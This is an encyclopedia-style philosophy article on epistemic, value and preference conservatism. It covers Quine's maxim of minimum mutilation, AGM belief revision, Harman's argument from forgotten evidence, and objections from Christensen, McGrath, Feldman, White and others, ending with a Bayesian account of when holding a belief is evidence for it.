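# Epistemic and Value Conservatism as Grounds for Minimal Change

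## What it means to change as little as possible, and the reasons offered for it

In philosophy, "conservatism" names several views on which the fact that a belief, a preference or an object such as a building is already in place counts in favour of keeping it. One of these views concerns repair. An agent who finds that her beliefs or preferences conflict must change something, and under this rule she should change as little as possible. Possible justifications for the rule are a subject for epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief), ethics and decision theory.

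A person is choosing among three jobs. She prefers a job in an archive to one in a bakery, the bakery to a clinic, and the clinic to the archive. Whichever job she takes, she would rather have another. To rank the jobs from best to worst, she has to reverse at least one of her three comparisons. Leaving ties aside, she could end up with any of six rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Comparisons she reverses | Number |
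|---|---|---|
| archive, bakery, clinic | clinic over archive | 1 |
| bakery, clinic, archive | archive over bakery | 1 |
| clinic, archive, bakery | bakery over clinic | 1 |
| archive, clinic, bakery | bakery over clinic, clinic over archive | 2 |
| bakery, archive, clinic | archive over bakery, clinic over archive | 2 |
| clinic, bakery, archive | archive over bakery, bakery over clinic | 2 |

If the number of reversals measures the size of a change, "change least" rules out the bottom three rankings and leaves the top three tied. The case for ruling out the bottom three is decent, because in each of them she makes an unnecessary reversal on top of one that would have been enough by itself. But the top three each put a different job first, so she still doesn't know which job to take.

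The rule also depends on how change is measured. Suppose she would rather withdraw a comparison than reverse it. Withdrawing only "clinic over archive" doesn't work if her preferences must be transitive (anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z), because the two comparisons she keeps imply that she prefers the archive to the clinic, which is the reversal she wanted to avoid. Withdrawing two comparisons avoids the reversal but leaves her with only one comparison. The word "little" doesn't determine whether one reversal is a smaller change than two withdrawals.

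She could break the tie by asking which comparisons she is surest of. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* develops a theory of minimal change in which an agent holds her more trusted preferences fixed while she revises the rest. If the job seeker is surest that she prefers the archive to the bakery and the bakery to the clinic, she should give up "clinic over archive" and take the archive job. But she would then be choosing the ranking by how much she trusts each comparison, and using the preference for small changes only to narrow the options.

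### Quine's maxim

A well-known wording of the rule comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) argues that statements about the world face the test of experience together, not one at a time. When experience conflicts with a person's beliefs, many different revisions would restore the fit. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none there could keep the belief by pleading hallucination, or even by amending a law of logic. In practice, people give up the belief. Quine attributed this to "our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible". That phrase describes how people revise their beliefs but does not by itself give a reason to revise them that way.

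In 1950 Quine wrote of a "conservative preference" for the least disturbing revisions, and in 1970 of "a maxim of minimum mutilation" (both quoted in Carlson's *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, 2015). Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) gives the fullest account of how the maxim works, using the example of an invented pink mineral, litholite. A mineralogist's hypothesis about litholite's chemical composition, together with accepted chemistry, implies that the mineral gives off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. He heats some and no hydrogen sulfide appears. From this he can logically conclude only that at least one of the premises behind his prediction is false.

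When a prediction fails, Quine's procedure starts from the whole set of sentences that implied it. The scientist first exempts any sentence that the implication did not need. From the rest he withdraws the one that seems most suspect, or least crucial to his theory overall. If the false prediction still follows, he restores that sentence and tries another, and if that fails too he withdraws both. Then he has to look through the rest of his theory for other sentences that imply what he has withdrawn, because those would bring it back. The maxim of minimum mutilation is to keep all these losses small. Quine used it to explain why scientists never blame arithmetic for a failed experiment. Mathematics enters into every branch of science, so the losses would spread to all of them.

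Quine weighed the maxim against simplicity. On his account, a scientist who sees a big enough gain in simplicity will accept a very large disturbance to get it.

Carlson shows how hard it is to define "disturbance" in this account, where it cannot be measured by counting sentences. In Carlson's view, giving up a law of logic is a large change because people rely on such laws when they draw inferences, and without the law they would lose their grounds for many conclusions they want to keep. On this reading, the size of a change depends on how much else rests on the thing changed. The change is not large merely because the law has instances in every subject, since a person can reject a generalisation and keep most of its instances. Someone who meets a black swan, for example, can still believe that the swans she saw before were white. She must give up only the instances she accepted solely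 because of the generalisation, and she might be glad to lose those.

Logicians have formalised the same idea in belief revision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes an idealised agent with a belief set, which contains every sentence she accepts and everything that follows from those sentences. When she receives a new sentence, she adds it and removes as few old ones as she can while keeping the set consistent. The standard version is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

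Preferences have had similar treatment. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares two models, one of them in the AGM style, of how an agent revises a preference order to keep it consistent after some of her preferences have changed. He notes that people often read both models as advice. The job seeker's position is slightly different from that of the agents in these models. In the standard AGM version, the agent must accept a new sentence, so she knows at least one thing to keep. The job seeker has no new information of this kind. She has noticed a circle in her existing preferences, and none of the comparisons in it has priority over the others.

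### Four claims under one name

Minimal repair, the preference for the smallest edit that fixes an inconsistency, is one of several claims that philosophers call conservatism.

Another reason offered for minimal change is epistemic conservatism, the view that already holding a belief bears on whether one may keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, which uses the view's other common name, separates three versions. In the first, a person may keep a belief as long as she has no special reason to give it up. In the second, she may keep a hypothesis even after learning of an incompatible rival that the evidence supports equally well. In the third and most ambitious, holding a belief itself gives the belief some justification.

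Value conservatism is about things in the world. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) calls this view value conservatism and notes that it conflicts with the theory that one should always bring about the most value. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) starts from the same intuition and asks what could explain it.

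The remaining claim is that when a person cares about something for its own sake, that gives her a reason to go on caring about it. This claim is compatible with values changing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences collects evidence that they do: favourite activities change as children grow up, appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and habit and imitation shape tastes. The entry also points out that self-restraint makes sense only if people can plan their future selves, for instance by curbing certain appetites. Since people influence which of their preferences last, it is fair to ask whether they have reason to favour the ones they already have.

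A person can hold any one of these four claims without the other three. For example, a retired teacher might be only an epistemic conservative. She believes that a treaty dates from 1648, has long forgotten where she learnt it, and thinks she may go on believing it until something counts against it. But she would swap her old school building for a better one without regret, and she does not mind if she cares about quite different things in ten years. When she finds a contradiction in her history notes, she throws them out and starts again.

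Her brother is a value conservative because he will not let the parish replace a carved medieval screen with a finer new one. He is not conservative about his beliefs, since he drops any belief whose evidence he cannot recall and rethinks all his opinions on a subject as soon as two of them clash. He would not mind losing his own love of carving either, provided that somebody else looked after the screen.

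A violinist might care only about keeping her own values. She would refuse a drug that replaced her love of music with an equally satisfying love of gardening. But she trades in her violin whenever a better one comes up, thinks that having believed something is no reason to believe it now, and works out her views on tempo from scratch when they conflict. Someone else who finds that two of her beliefs about the bus timetable conflict may change one and leave the rest alone because checking them all would take the afternoon. She can do this while denying that having held the other beliefs makes them any better supported, and without being attached to heirlooms or her present tastes.

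Value conservatism and the claim that people have reason to keep their own values are the easiest two to confuse, because people usually want to protect what they care about, but they can support opposite choices. Suppose a woman who loves old houses learns that ten years as a property developer would let her save a whole street of them but would also leave her indifferent to old houses. The worth of the street is a reason to take the job, but if she has reason to keep her own values, that is a reason to turn it down.

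Two other views are also called conservatism. Political conservatism is a family of positions on government, tradition and social change, and a person can accept or reject all four claims above without taking a side on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* defines its subject as the view that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. A seeming is different from a belief, since an illusion still looks real to people who know it is an illusion.

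### Four kinds of reason

The reasons people give for these claims vary as much as the claims do. Some people appeal to the worth of what exists, some to a person's present goals, some to the effort a change would take, and some to truth.

Cohen's case rests on the value of what is preserved. According to a review of his *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he was mostly concerned with the value an object has as the particular valuable thing it is, and he did not think this value always outweighs other considerations. His reason applies only to things that have value, so it covers the medieval screen but not a man's spite towards his neighbour, which nobody should preserve just because it exists. Concluding that people should keep their own values requires a further premise, that caring about something is itself valuable, whatever its object. Extending the argument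 to beliefs looks harder still, because a false belief about train times, for example, is not valuable in this way.

Present goals seem better suited to defending one's own values. A person judges any proposed change by what she cares about now, so a change that would make her stop pursuing those things will usually look bad to her. But this does not obviously favour small repairs. In the three-job case, every two-reversal ranking contains a needless reversal, so her goals and the count of reversals rule out the same rankings. With four or more jobs, they can favour different rankings, because reversing one comparison that matters a great deal to her may set back her goals more than reversing two that hardly matter. Goals are also an awkward ground for belief. A candidate who believes that she is well qualified may do better at the interview, which gives her a reason to want the belief but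 does not show whether she is qualified.

Effort is the most modest of the four reasons and the hardest to deny. People have finite memories and lose track of why they believe what they believe, and rethinking takes time and energy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but objects that the benefit is practical, because keeping a belief to avoid the trouble of changing it does nothing to ensure that the belief is warranted. It also mentions philosophers who accept practical reasons for belief, and for them the objection is weaker. Even so, effort supports small changes only when they take less work than large ones, and sometimes they don't. Copying out a new address book can be quicker than correcting an old one. This reason would also disappear if a repair took no effort, whereas somebody who thinks that the medieval screen deserves to stay would think so even if replacing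 it took none.

An epistemic conservative most needs reasons that concern truth. One simple argument is that if most of a person's beliefs are true, she will tend to lose fewer truths if she discards fewer beliefs when repairing them. This is a reason to make small repairs, but it depends on the premise that most of her beliefs are true. Support for that premise comes from how she acquired them (from good sources, say, or careful observation), and the mere fact that she holds them adds nothing. The argument would apply to preferences only if they can be correct or mistaken in the way beliefs can, which philosophers dispute.

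Quine's own reason does not fit neatly under any one of these. In *Pursuit of Truth*, the ultimate objective in choosing a revision is future success in prediction, although he called the considerations that guide revision pragmatic, which might suggest saving effort. He presents small mutilation and simplicity as the maxims by which scientists try to achieve that objective. He does not argue there that smaller revisions predict better than larger ones, and he admits that there is no recipe. Someone who takes prediction as the test can therefore hold the maxim of small mutilation only provisionally, as long as theories patched in small ways keep predicting well.

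## Keeping a belief when nothing counts against it

Someone who changes as little as she can when repairing her beliefs will keep most of them, including many whose evidence she has long forgotten. Two versions of epistemic conservatism would allow her to keep a belief: perseverance conservatism when she has no special reason to give it up, and differential conservatism when it is a hypothesis she already believes and she discovers an incompatible rival with equally good support.

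The retired teacher who believes that a treaty dates from 1648 needs only perseverance conservatism, because nothing has made her doubt the date. Suppose a doctor has blamed a patient's rash on a new soap, and then learns that a new washing powder would explain it just as well. Differential conservatism lets her keep believing that the soap caused the rash, despite the tie.

Perseverance conservatism also lets the doctor stay with the soap, unless an equal rival counts as a special reason to give a belief up. If it does, she needs differential conservatism to justify staying. A person could also accept differential conservatism alone, demanding evidence for every belief and favouring the one she already holds only when the evidence is tied. She would then tell the teacher to drop the date and the doctor to stay with the soap.

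Neither rule helps much with a contradiction itself. A person who finds that two of her beliefs conflict has a special reason to give up at least one of them. Since she already holds both, the fact that she holds them gives her no reason to keep one rather than the other. The rules could justify leaving her other beliefs alone while she deals with those two.

### Harman's argument from forgotten evidence

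The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended perseverance conservatism in *Change in View* (1986). He compared two theories of when a person may go on believing something. On the foundations theory, as Doyle describes it in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), she should hold a belief if and only if she has a satisfactory reason for it, so she must give it up when she loses her last reason. On the coherence theory, she needs a reason only to change her mind, and a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with her others.

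Harman observes that people often have good evidence when they form a belief, but tend to forget the evidence and keep the belief. To follow the foundations theory, they would have to keep track of which beliefs rest on which, and hardly anyone does. So a person who took the theory seriously would have to give up most of what she believes. Harman thought rationality could not require this. He concluded that the coherence theory is correct, and that people may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to".

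The argument relies on the mental effort of keeping track of one's reasons, not the effort of changing one's mind. Keeping track of every reason would clutter the mind with things nobody needs, and a rule requiring it would be a poor one because people could not follow it. The argument does not require the claim that the teacher's belief about the treaty is justified because keeping it takes little effort.

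This reasoning applies only to agents with limited memories. In 1979 Doyle, a computer scientist, published a program that stored reasons alongside the items they supported and dropped any item that no longer had a sound argument for it. To keep changes small, he designed the program to choose a set of items as close as possible to the old one when the surviving reasons allowed several, although in practice it only approximated this. Doyle therefore argues that the concern to conserve beliefs applies equally under the foundations theory. Someone who rejects Harman's conclusion can still favour minimal repair.

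Harman also drew on experiments in which people kept beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) showed participants 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note in each pair. The experimenters then told some participants that they had been right 24 times, others that they had been right only 10 times, and a third group that they had done about average. Afterwards they explained that these scores were false and had been fixed in advance. Participants who had been given higher scores still estimated that they had really done better. A fuller debriefing, which also described the tendency to cling to discredited impressions, largely removed the effect.

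According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in such experiments keep their belief because they don't recall that it first came from the discredited evidence. That seems doubtful for participants who had heard their scores earlier in the same session. They may instead have found other support for the belief. For example, a woman who hears that she scored 24 might remind herself that she has always been a good judge of people, and she would still think so after the debriefing. On either explanation, the experiments support Harman's premise that people don't keep their beliefs tied to their evidence, but they don't show that people are entitled to keep those beliefs. If anything, the participants seem wrong to have kept theirs, since they had just received a special reason to drop what they believed about their performance.

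The last step in Harman's argument is the weakest. The foundations theory may well be too demanding, but his coherence theory is not the only alternative. A person might still have evidence for a belief without being able to name its source, or the belief might keep the justification it had when she formed it.

### The population of India and the unseen coin

In 1994, the philosopher David Christensen argued that conservatism does not explain why it can be reasonable to keep a belief whose source one has forgotten. He believes that India has more people than the United States, but has forgotten where he learnt it. He then imagines flipping a coin that lands out of sight and deciding, without looking, to believe that it came up tails. He can cite no grounds for either belief, yet only the one about India seems reasonable to keep. If conservatism made that belief reasonable, he argued, it should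 do the same for the belief about the coin.

Christensen explained the difference by pointing to his other beliefs. He believes he got the fact about India from some reliable source, and that nobody has contradicted him even though his family often talks about both countries. He has no comparable beliefs about the coin. On this account, his belief about India rests on evidence he still has, so conservatism is unnecessary.

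The philosopher Hamid Vahid, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, replies that the cases differ because Christensen has forgotten his evidence about India but never had any about the coin. Vahid also doubts that the India case involves forgotten evidence in the relevant sense. Christensen has forgotten only what his source was, and he still knows that it was reliable, which is enough to justify the belief.

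The second reply seems correct, but it concedes much to Christensen. If beliefs with forgotten sources usually come with background evidence of this kind, perseverance conservatism would be needed in fewer cases than Harman supposed, namely those where that evidence is missing or too weak.

### Memory beliefs and where they came from

McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, argues that such cases are common. He is very confident that there were three Punic Wars. He knows a few other things about the wars, but they are little evidence that there were exactly three. He has better evidence of this kind that it will rain later in the week, because he has just looked at the forecast, but it would still be irrational for him to be as sure of the rain as he is of the number of wars.

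He could add that he remembers there being three, but a young child can rationally believe things she remembers without having any beliefs about her memory. Appealing to a feeling of remembering does not help much either, since people reason from remembered facts all the time without any such feeling. It is also not enough that they would have the feeling if they stopped to think. Someone who has forgotten her childhood telephone number might recognise it on hearing it, but that does not mean she had evidence for it beforehand. McGrath concludes that people often have too little current evidence to explain why it is rational for them to keep believing what they remember.

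The other alternative to Harman's theory is that a belief keeps its original standing. Vahid suggests that a belief that started out with adequate grounds is still justified if the person has no defeater for it (a consideration that removes or weakens its justification). If she forgets the grounds, she loses only her ability to show that the belief is justified. On this view, if the teacher read her date in a sound textbook, her belief is as justified as it was then. McGrath calls a view of this kind preservationism. In the form he discusses, which he attributes mainly to the philosopher Tyler Burge, it also implies that a badly formed belief remains irrational until the person gets special reasons for holding it.

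McGrath's counterexample to preservationism is a man who believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, though Hannibal was dead by then. The man got the idea from his six-year-old son, whom he had good reason to think unreliable at the time, but he has forgotten this and has since come across nothing that bears on the question. Preservationism implies that he should give up this belief but keep his belief that there were three Punic Wars. But nothing in his present state of mind favours treating the two beliefs differently, and dropping only one would seem arbitrary to him. McGrath thinks he is rational to keep both.

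A critic could answer that the man is merely blameless, like someone who commits the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of heads to make tails more likely) without knowing it is one. McGrath replies that the Hannibal belief makes as much sense, given what the man now has to go on, as most of his historical knowledge does. McGrath also accepts that whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on its history, which narrows the disagreement. But a person deciding what to do with a belief today cannot use a history she cannot recover, so McGrath has the better case on that question.

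On his view, the permission lapses if the person has a defeater or could construct one from what she already knows by an ordinary exercise of her abilities. The man who reasons by the gambler's fallacy loses the permission because he remembers his reasoning and could see what is wrong with it. The same restriction would deal with Christensen's coin case, since the man who flipped the coin remembers that he didn't look. The person with the Hannibal belief, however, no longer has what she would need to construct a defeater.

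Another case, from Christensen (2000), tests perseverance conservatism more directly. An amateur who is fairly knowledgeable about fish meets an ichthyologist at a party. He owns a device that scans both their brains, finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree and replaces his belief with hers. Christensen thinks the man should switch it on, although he has no special reason to doubt any particular belief. McGrath agrees but denies that this refutes conservatism, because switching on the device is an action, much like asking the expert a question. A person can have good reason to ask and still be rational in keeping her present belief until she hears the answer. If that is right, permission to keep a belief is not a reason to protect it from change.

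The permission also has an awkward consequence when people forget on purpose. Suppose a man sees his brother-in-law with an unfamiliar woman several times, concludes on that evidence alone that his brother-in-law is having an affair, and then takes a pill that erases his memories of the sightings. On McGrath's view, the belief becomes more defensible once the man cannot recall how thin the evidence was. McGrath accepts that this is counterintuitive, but replies that the belief may still be unreliable and fall short of knowledge.

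Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), defends a related permission by appeal to truth. He considers people whose evidence has become less informative about their position in the world, and argues that they should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported. If they weaken those beliefs to match their remaining evidence, the beliefs will foreseeably become less accurate, and they will be open to bets that are sure to lose them money overall. But his argument concerns only beliefs that once had good support, so it applies to the teacher if her textbook was sound, but not to the man with the Hannibal belief.

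### Keeping a hypothesis against an equal rival

Differential conservatism needs a separate defence, because the doctor has not forgotten anything. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar offered one in 1975. In a passage that Koons (2006) quotes, Sklar starts from the claim that all justification is "local", meaning that people justify their beliefs one at a time, relying on other beliefs that are not in question at that moment. Two people could therefore have entire systems of belief that contradict each other, with every belief in each system justified by the rest of that system. Someone who discovers such a rival to her own system cannot use local justification to choose between them. Sklar held that she may keep what she already believes.

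Vahid objects that the background beliefs can support other beliefs only if they are justified themselves. They might be justified just because people hold them, but Sklar rejected that view as too strong. Or they might be justified because they fit together, in which case, Vahid argues, coherence provides the justification and differential conservatism is redundant. This last step is less convincing, since two systems can be equally coherent, and coherence then doesn't settle which to keep.

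Sklar's argument is also difficult to use for everyday ties. A person who suspended judgement between two complete systems of belief would be left believing almost nothing, so she has to favour one somehow. But the doctor can quite easily suspend judgement between soap and washing powder, and ask the patient to stop using one of them to see what happens.

The philosopher Marc Moffett replies that smaller ties are very common too, and that people who suspended judgement in all of them would have to be neutral about much of what they investigate. He relies on the stronger claim that holding a belief gives it some justification. Vahid doubts that the inconvenience of neutrality is the right kind of reason for keeping a belief, since it may show only that keeping the belief is useful.

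Vahid also objects that differential conservatism can treat two people with the same grounds differently. Suppose that the doctor's colleague first blamed the washing powder, then learnt that the soap would explain the rash equally well, and switched because she found the soap a more elegant explanation. Both doctors now believe, on the same medical evidence, that the soap caused the rash. Under differential conservatism, the first doctor is justified, but according to Vahid her colleague is not, because she should have stuck with the powder. Yet philosophers commonly hold that two beliefs cannot differ in justification if they are alike in their grounds, in how they arose and in how well they cohere with the person's other beliefs.

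This objection assumes that a body of evidence permits at most one attitude to any proposition. Permissivists, whose view *Dynamic Permissivism* (Podgorski 2016) discusses at length, hold instead that two people can rationally have different attitudes on the same evidence. If they are right, the colleague may also believe the soap hypothesis, and the supposed difference disappears. If they are wrong, differential conservatism has a problem even before anyone switches hypotheses, because it allows two doctors who started with different hypotheses to keep them on the same evidence. So its defenders probably have to accept permissivism or say that justification depends partly on a person's history with a hypothesis.

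The objection from a growing number of rivals does not depend on that claim. Suppose the doctor learns of a third explanation for the rash, then a fourth and a fifth, all incompatible and equally good. Differential conservatism, applied each time, would let her keep believing that the soap caused it. Vahid thinks that each discovery should make her less sure, because it gives her more reason to suspect that she misjudged the evidence. If she treats the five explanations as equally likely, none can have a probability above one in five. A permissivist might reply that she was allowed to favour the soap from the start. But she has since found four possibilities she had overlooked, and it is hard to see how her confidence could stay the same.

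Some conservatives concede part of this. The philosopher Kevin McCain has proposed a version of conservatism in which a person loses her justification for a belief if her reasons for and against it are equally good and denying it would fit at least as well with everything else she thinks. The doctor could still keep the soap as a working hypothesis and test it first, while lowering her confidence in it. That is sensible medical practice, but it is a much weaker position than the one Sklar was defending.

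### When to reopen a question

Podgorski (2016), in *Dynamic Conservatism*, thinks that norms of rationality govern the process of considering a question, including how to think it through and when to start. Conservatives and their critics both assume that these norms govern states of mind such as belief, so they ask whether a given belief is justified at a given moment. Podgorski rejects that assumption and tries to keep what is attractive in conservatism.

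His central norm belongs to the second kind. When a person's evidence no longer makes a belief worth holding, she is not always required to reconsider it. Leaving the question closed is the default, and she needs a reason to open it, such as caring whether the belief is true or having much better evidence than when she last thought about it. There can also be reasons not to open it, such as the time it would take or her evidence having got worse.

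On Podgorski's view, the teacher's forgetting gives her a reason not to reconsider the date. She was better placed to judge it when she had the book in front of her, and she would now be deciding on poorer evidence. The time and effort involved also bear on whether she should spend the afternoon thinking about the question, though not on whether the treaty dates from 1648. Podgorski can say all this without claiming that merely believing something helps to justify it. Christensen's coin case is not a counterexample to his view either, because the man's mistake was to make up his mind without looking.

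Podgorski's norm supports leaving uninvolved beliefs alone. A person who finds a contradiction has a reason to reopen the questions on which her beliefs conflict, but usually not the rest, unless the contradiction suggests that some common source was unreliable. But the norm appears to give little support to differential conservatism. When the doctor learns about the washing powder, she has new information on a question that matters to her patient, so she should think again. Once she does, the soap gets no advantage from being the explanation she thought of first.

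Podgorski concedes one kind of case, in which a person reopens a question and has nothing to go on. Suppose the town asks the teacher for the date of the treaty, to carve on a monument. It now matters that she gets the date right, so she has reason to reconsider. If she knows that her memory for dates is good, she can rely on that and reaffirm her belief. If she has no such information, Podgorski's view does not endorse reaffirming it, although on McGrath's she could keep it. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Podgorski says that these are the cases where sticking with a belief seems least rational anyway. He admits that if conservatives regard them as central, his view has "a genuine disadvantage". The loss is probably small for adults, since most have some idea of how far they can trust their memories. A young child may have none, and if somebody gives her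 a reason to reconsider something she remembers, Podgorski's view does not endorse her simply reaffirming it.

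## Whether believing something helps to justify it

Generation conservatism is the view that believing something helps to justify it, even if the person formed the belief a moment ago and has forgotten nothing. If this is right, a young child who has no idea how good her memory is could still justifiably reaffirm what she remembers. The view would also explain why people may keep their beliefs, whereas perseverance conservatism only permits them to.

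The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the standard statement of the view in 1980. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that anything people find themselves believing has "some presumption in its favor", provided their other beliefs do not explicitly contradict it. He considered this the lowest degree of justification, so even a poor belief could have it.

If Chisholm is right, concern for truth gives us a reason to keep changes to our beliefs small. When a person finds that two of her beliefs contradict each other, neither has the presumption in its favour. But her other beliefs still have it, so if she discards ten of them along with one of the contradictory pair, she loses ten beliefs that each had something in their favour.

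### Starting from the beliefs one has

Conservatives often argue that people have no choice but to trust what they already believe. The argument has seven steps:

1. Inquirers want to believe what is true and avoid believing what is false.
2. They can either discard every belief that is not certain, as Descartes advised, or work with the beliefs they have.
3. Someone who discarded everything uncertain would have almost nothing left to rebuild with.
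4. So inquirers must work with the beliefs they have, including their beliefs about which methods are reliable.
5. They cannot step outside all these beliefs to check their methods, because every check relies on some method they already trust.
6. If the beliefs they start from had no standing at all, those beliefs could not justify any others.
7. So the beliefs they start from have some justification simply because people hold them.

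Steps 1 to 5 are hard to deny. A woman who doubts her eyesight can go to an optician, but then she relies on her hearing, her memory and her belief that opticians are competent. Step 6 is plausible too, although a sceptic can accept it and conclude that nobody is justified in believing anything. To reach step 7, a conservative has to assume that some beliefs are justified.

Even with that assumption, step 7 does not follow. Steps 1 to 6 show at most that the starting beliefs need some standing, and step 7 adds a claim about where they get it. They might get it from experience, from fitting together, or from being formed in a reliable way. The philosopher Crispin Wright, for example, thinks people need a prior entitlement to certain presuppositions, such as that the world exists and that their senses are reliable. They might have that entitlement because so much inquiry depends on the presuppositions,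 in which case believing them would add nothing.

The argument also covers fewer beliefs than Chisholm's principle does. People cannot inquire without trusting some of their methods, but the retired teacher could inquire without her belief about the treaty's date. Koons defends conservatism only for what he calls basic beliefs, and he appeals to how inquiry corrects itself over time and among many people.

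The philosopher Roger White objects in *Epistemic Subjectivism* (2007), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the same reasoning would license people to avoid all challenges to their beliefs. He imagines a person wondering whether to rethink one of her beliefs. If she does, she might change her mind, and since she now thinks the belief is true, she thinks that changing her mind would lead her into error. She wants to avoid error, so she had better avoid every challenge and "cling dogmatically" to what she believes. White assumes that nobody wants to endorse this attitude.

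A conservative can reply that White's character overlooks her own fallibility. Suppose a traveller is 90 per cent sure that her train leaves at six, and thinks the station timetable is right 99 per cent of the time. By her own reckoning, she has a one in ten chance of being wrong if she doesn't look, and a one in a hundred chance if she looks and believes the timetable. So she should look, even from her present perspective. White's reasoning works only for someone who treats a belief as certain while deciding whether to test it, which a presumption of the lowest degree does not require.

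### Foley's case and the two suspects

The philosopher Richard Foley thought that Chisholm's principle was too strong. He described a person whose belief isn't explicitly contradicted by anything else she believes, even though it would be more reasonable in her circumstances to believe the opposite. Suppose a man believes that his neighbours are away, even though their lights are on, their car is in the drive and he can hear their piano. None of this explicitly contradicts his belief, so the principle gives it a presumption in its favour.

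Vahid replies that Foley has not described the case fully. He argues that if the person has no evidence either way, Foley begs the question by calling the opposite belief more reasonable. If she has better evidence for the opposite belief, Vahid says the principle does not apply, because it covers only beliefs that a person has no reasons against. But Chisholm's wording excludes only explicit contradiction, and the lights, the car and the piano do not explicitly contradict the man's belief. A conservative who gives Vahid's answer therefore has to amend the wording. Another option is to keep the wording and say that the man's belief still has a presumption in its favor, but one far too weak to outweigh the evidence against it.

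The philosopher Richard Feldman gives a harder case. Detective Jones has narrowed the suspects in a crime to two men, Lefty and Righty, and has equally good reasons to think that each did it. He should suspend judgement, but suppose he comes to believe that Lefty did it. If believing something helps to justify it, Jones now has more in favour of Lefty's guilt than of Righty's. He would have turned an unjustified belief into a justified one by adopting it, which is why philosophers call this the conversion objection.

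McGrath answers that Jones still remembers how balanced the evidence was, and so has all he needs to construct a defeater. McGrath has to limit this answer, or any hidden flaw in a person's beliefs would make her irrational. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom that, as Bertrand Russell showed, leads to a contradiction. Frege already had the beliefs needed to construct Russell's objection, but constructing it took brilliance, whereas Jones needs no brilliance to see that his evidence is tied. McGrath therefore counts Frege as rational until Russell presented the paradox to him.

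McCain's 2008 principle deals with Jones more directly. Under it, a person is justified in retaining a belief that is not itself incoherent unless one of two conditions defeats it. The first is that she has better reasons for thinking the belief false than true. The second, which counted against the doctor's soap hypothesis, is that her reasons each way are equal and the belief fits no better than its denial with her other beliefs.

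Jones's reasons for thinking Lefty innocent are as good as, but no better than, his reasons for thinking him guilty. If nothing else Jones believes favours Lefty's guilt, he loses his justification for believing it under the tie condition. Conclusions he has drawn from that belief, such as that Lefty's alibi must be a lie, do not help. When McCain tests how well a belief fits with a person's other beliefs, he excludes any that depend directly on it for their own justification.

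Vahid objects that evidence and coherence provide all the justification under this principle. McCain does not count the belief itself among the person's reasons, and he compares its role to that of an absence of defeaters. Vahid is right about cases where the evidence is tied. If Lefty's guilt fits better with what Jones knows about local burglars, that fit is the reason to think Lefty guilty, and a colleague who had not made up her mind could appeal to it too.

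The charge is too strong if it means that the belief never makes a difference. Suppose the evidence slightly supports Lefty's guilt, but not enough for the colleague to conclude that he did it. Neither of McCain's conditions applies, so if Jones already believes that Lefty did it, Jones may go on believing it while the colleague suspends judgement. The belief makes a difference here, but the conversion objection applies again, because Jones can make a belief justified just by forming it whenever the evidence slightly supports it.

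McCain also claims that his principle answers sceptics, who point out that a person's experiences could be the same if she were dreaming or a brain in a vat. He replies that she has no better evidence for those hypotheses than for an external world, and that an external world fits better with her other beliefs, such as that it is raining. Vahid objects that McCain can use the belief about the rain only if it is justified independently of the belief in an external world. Philosophers known as dogmatists think it is, because they hold that experience alone can justify such a belief when there are no defeaters. Wright denies this. So McCain's answer depends on a theory of perception, and someone who accepts that theory can answer the sceptic without conservatism.

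### What a belief is evidence of

The boost objection is that if believing something adds support for it, it should apparently do so even when a person already has plenty. A juror with good evidence that a witness is lying could then strengthen her case by concluding that he is lying, since she would have both the evidence and the belief.

McCain, following Feldman, replies that new support doesn't always add to old. McGrath, for example, knows that Lincoln is the capital of Nebraska, and he gains nothing if somebody tells him so again. He also imagines two conversations about birds. In one, a friend tells a man not to expect many birds at his feeder in summer, which gives him a reason to believe it. In the other, the friend reasons aloud that the birds won't bother much with the feeder in summer because there are worms and insects about. Once the man has heard this reasoning, learning that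 she accepts the conclusion gives him no further reason to believe it, unless he thinks she is a better judge of the evidence. McGrath thinks the same holds for a person's own beliefs when she knows what evidence she had.

Probability theory helps to explain why. Suppose that, apart from the fact that she believes it, a person has no more reason to think a proposition p true than false. Its probability is then 1/2. Suppose also that she would believe p with chance 0.8 if it were true and with chance 0.4 if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, which relates the probability of a hypothesis to how well it predicts the evidence, the probability of p given that she believes it is

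(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

Her belief is therefore evidence for p. She is twice as likely to believe p if it is true as if it is false, so her belief doubles the odds of p from 1:1 to 2:1. But the man who decides that an unseen coin landed tails was just as likely to decide this if it landed heads, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

Holding a belief can even be evidence against it. Suppose an anxious student has a 0.4 chance of believing she failed an exam if she did fail, and a 0.8 chance of believing it if she passed. If failing and passing are otherwise equally likely, she should lower her probability of having failed to 1/3 when she notices that she believes she failed. She holds her belief just as the others hold theirs, so the difference must come from something else. It depends on whether a person is more likely to believe something when it is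 true than when it is false, which is a kind of reliability.

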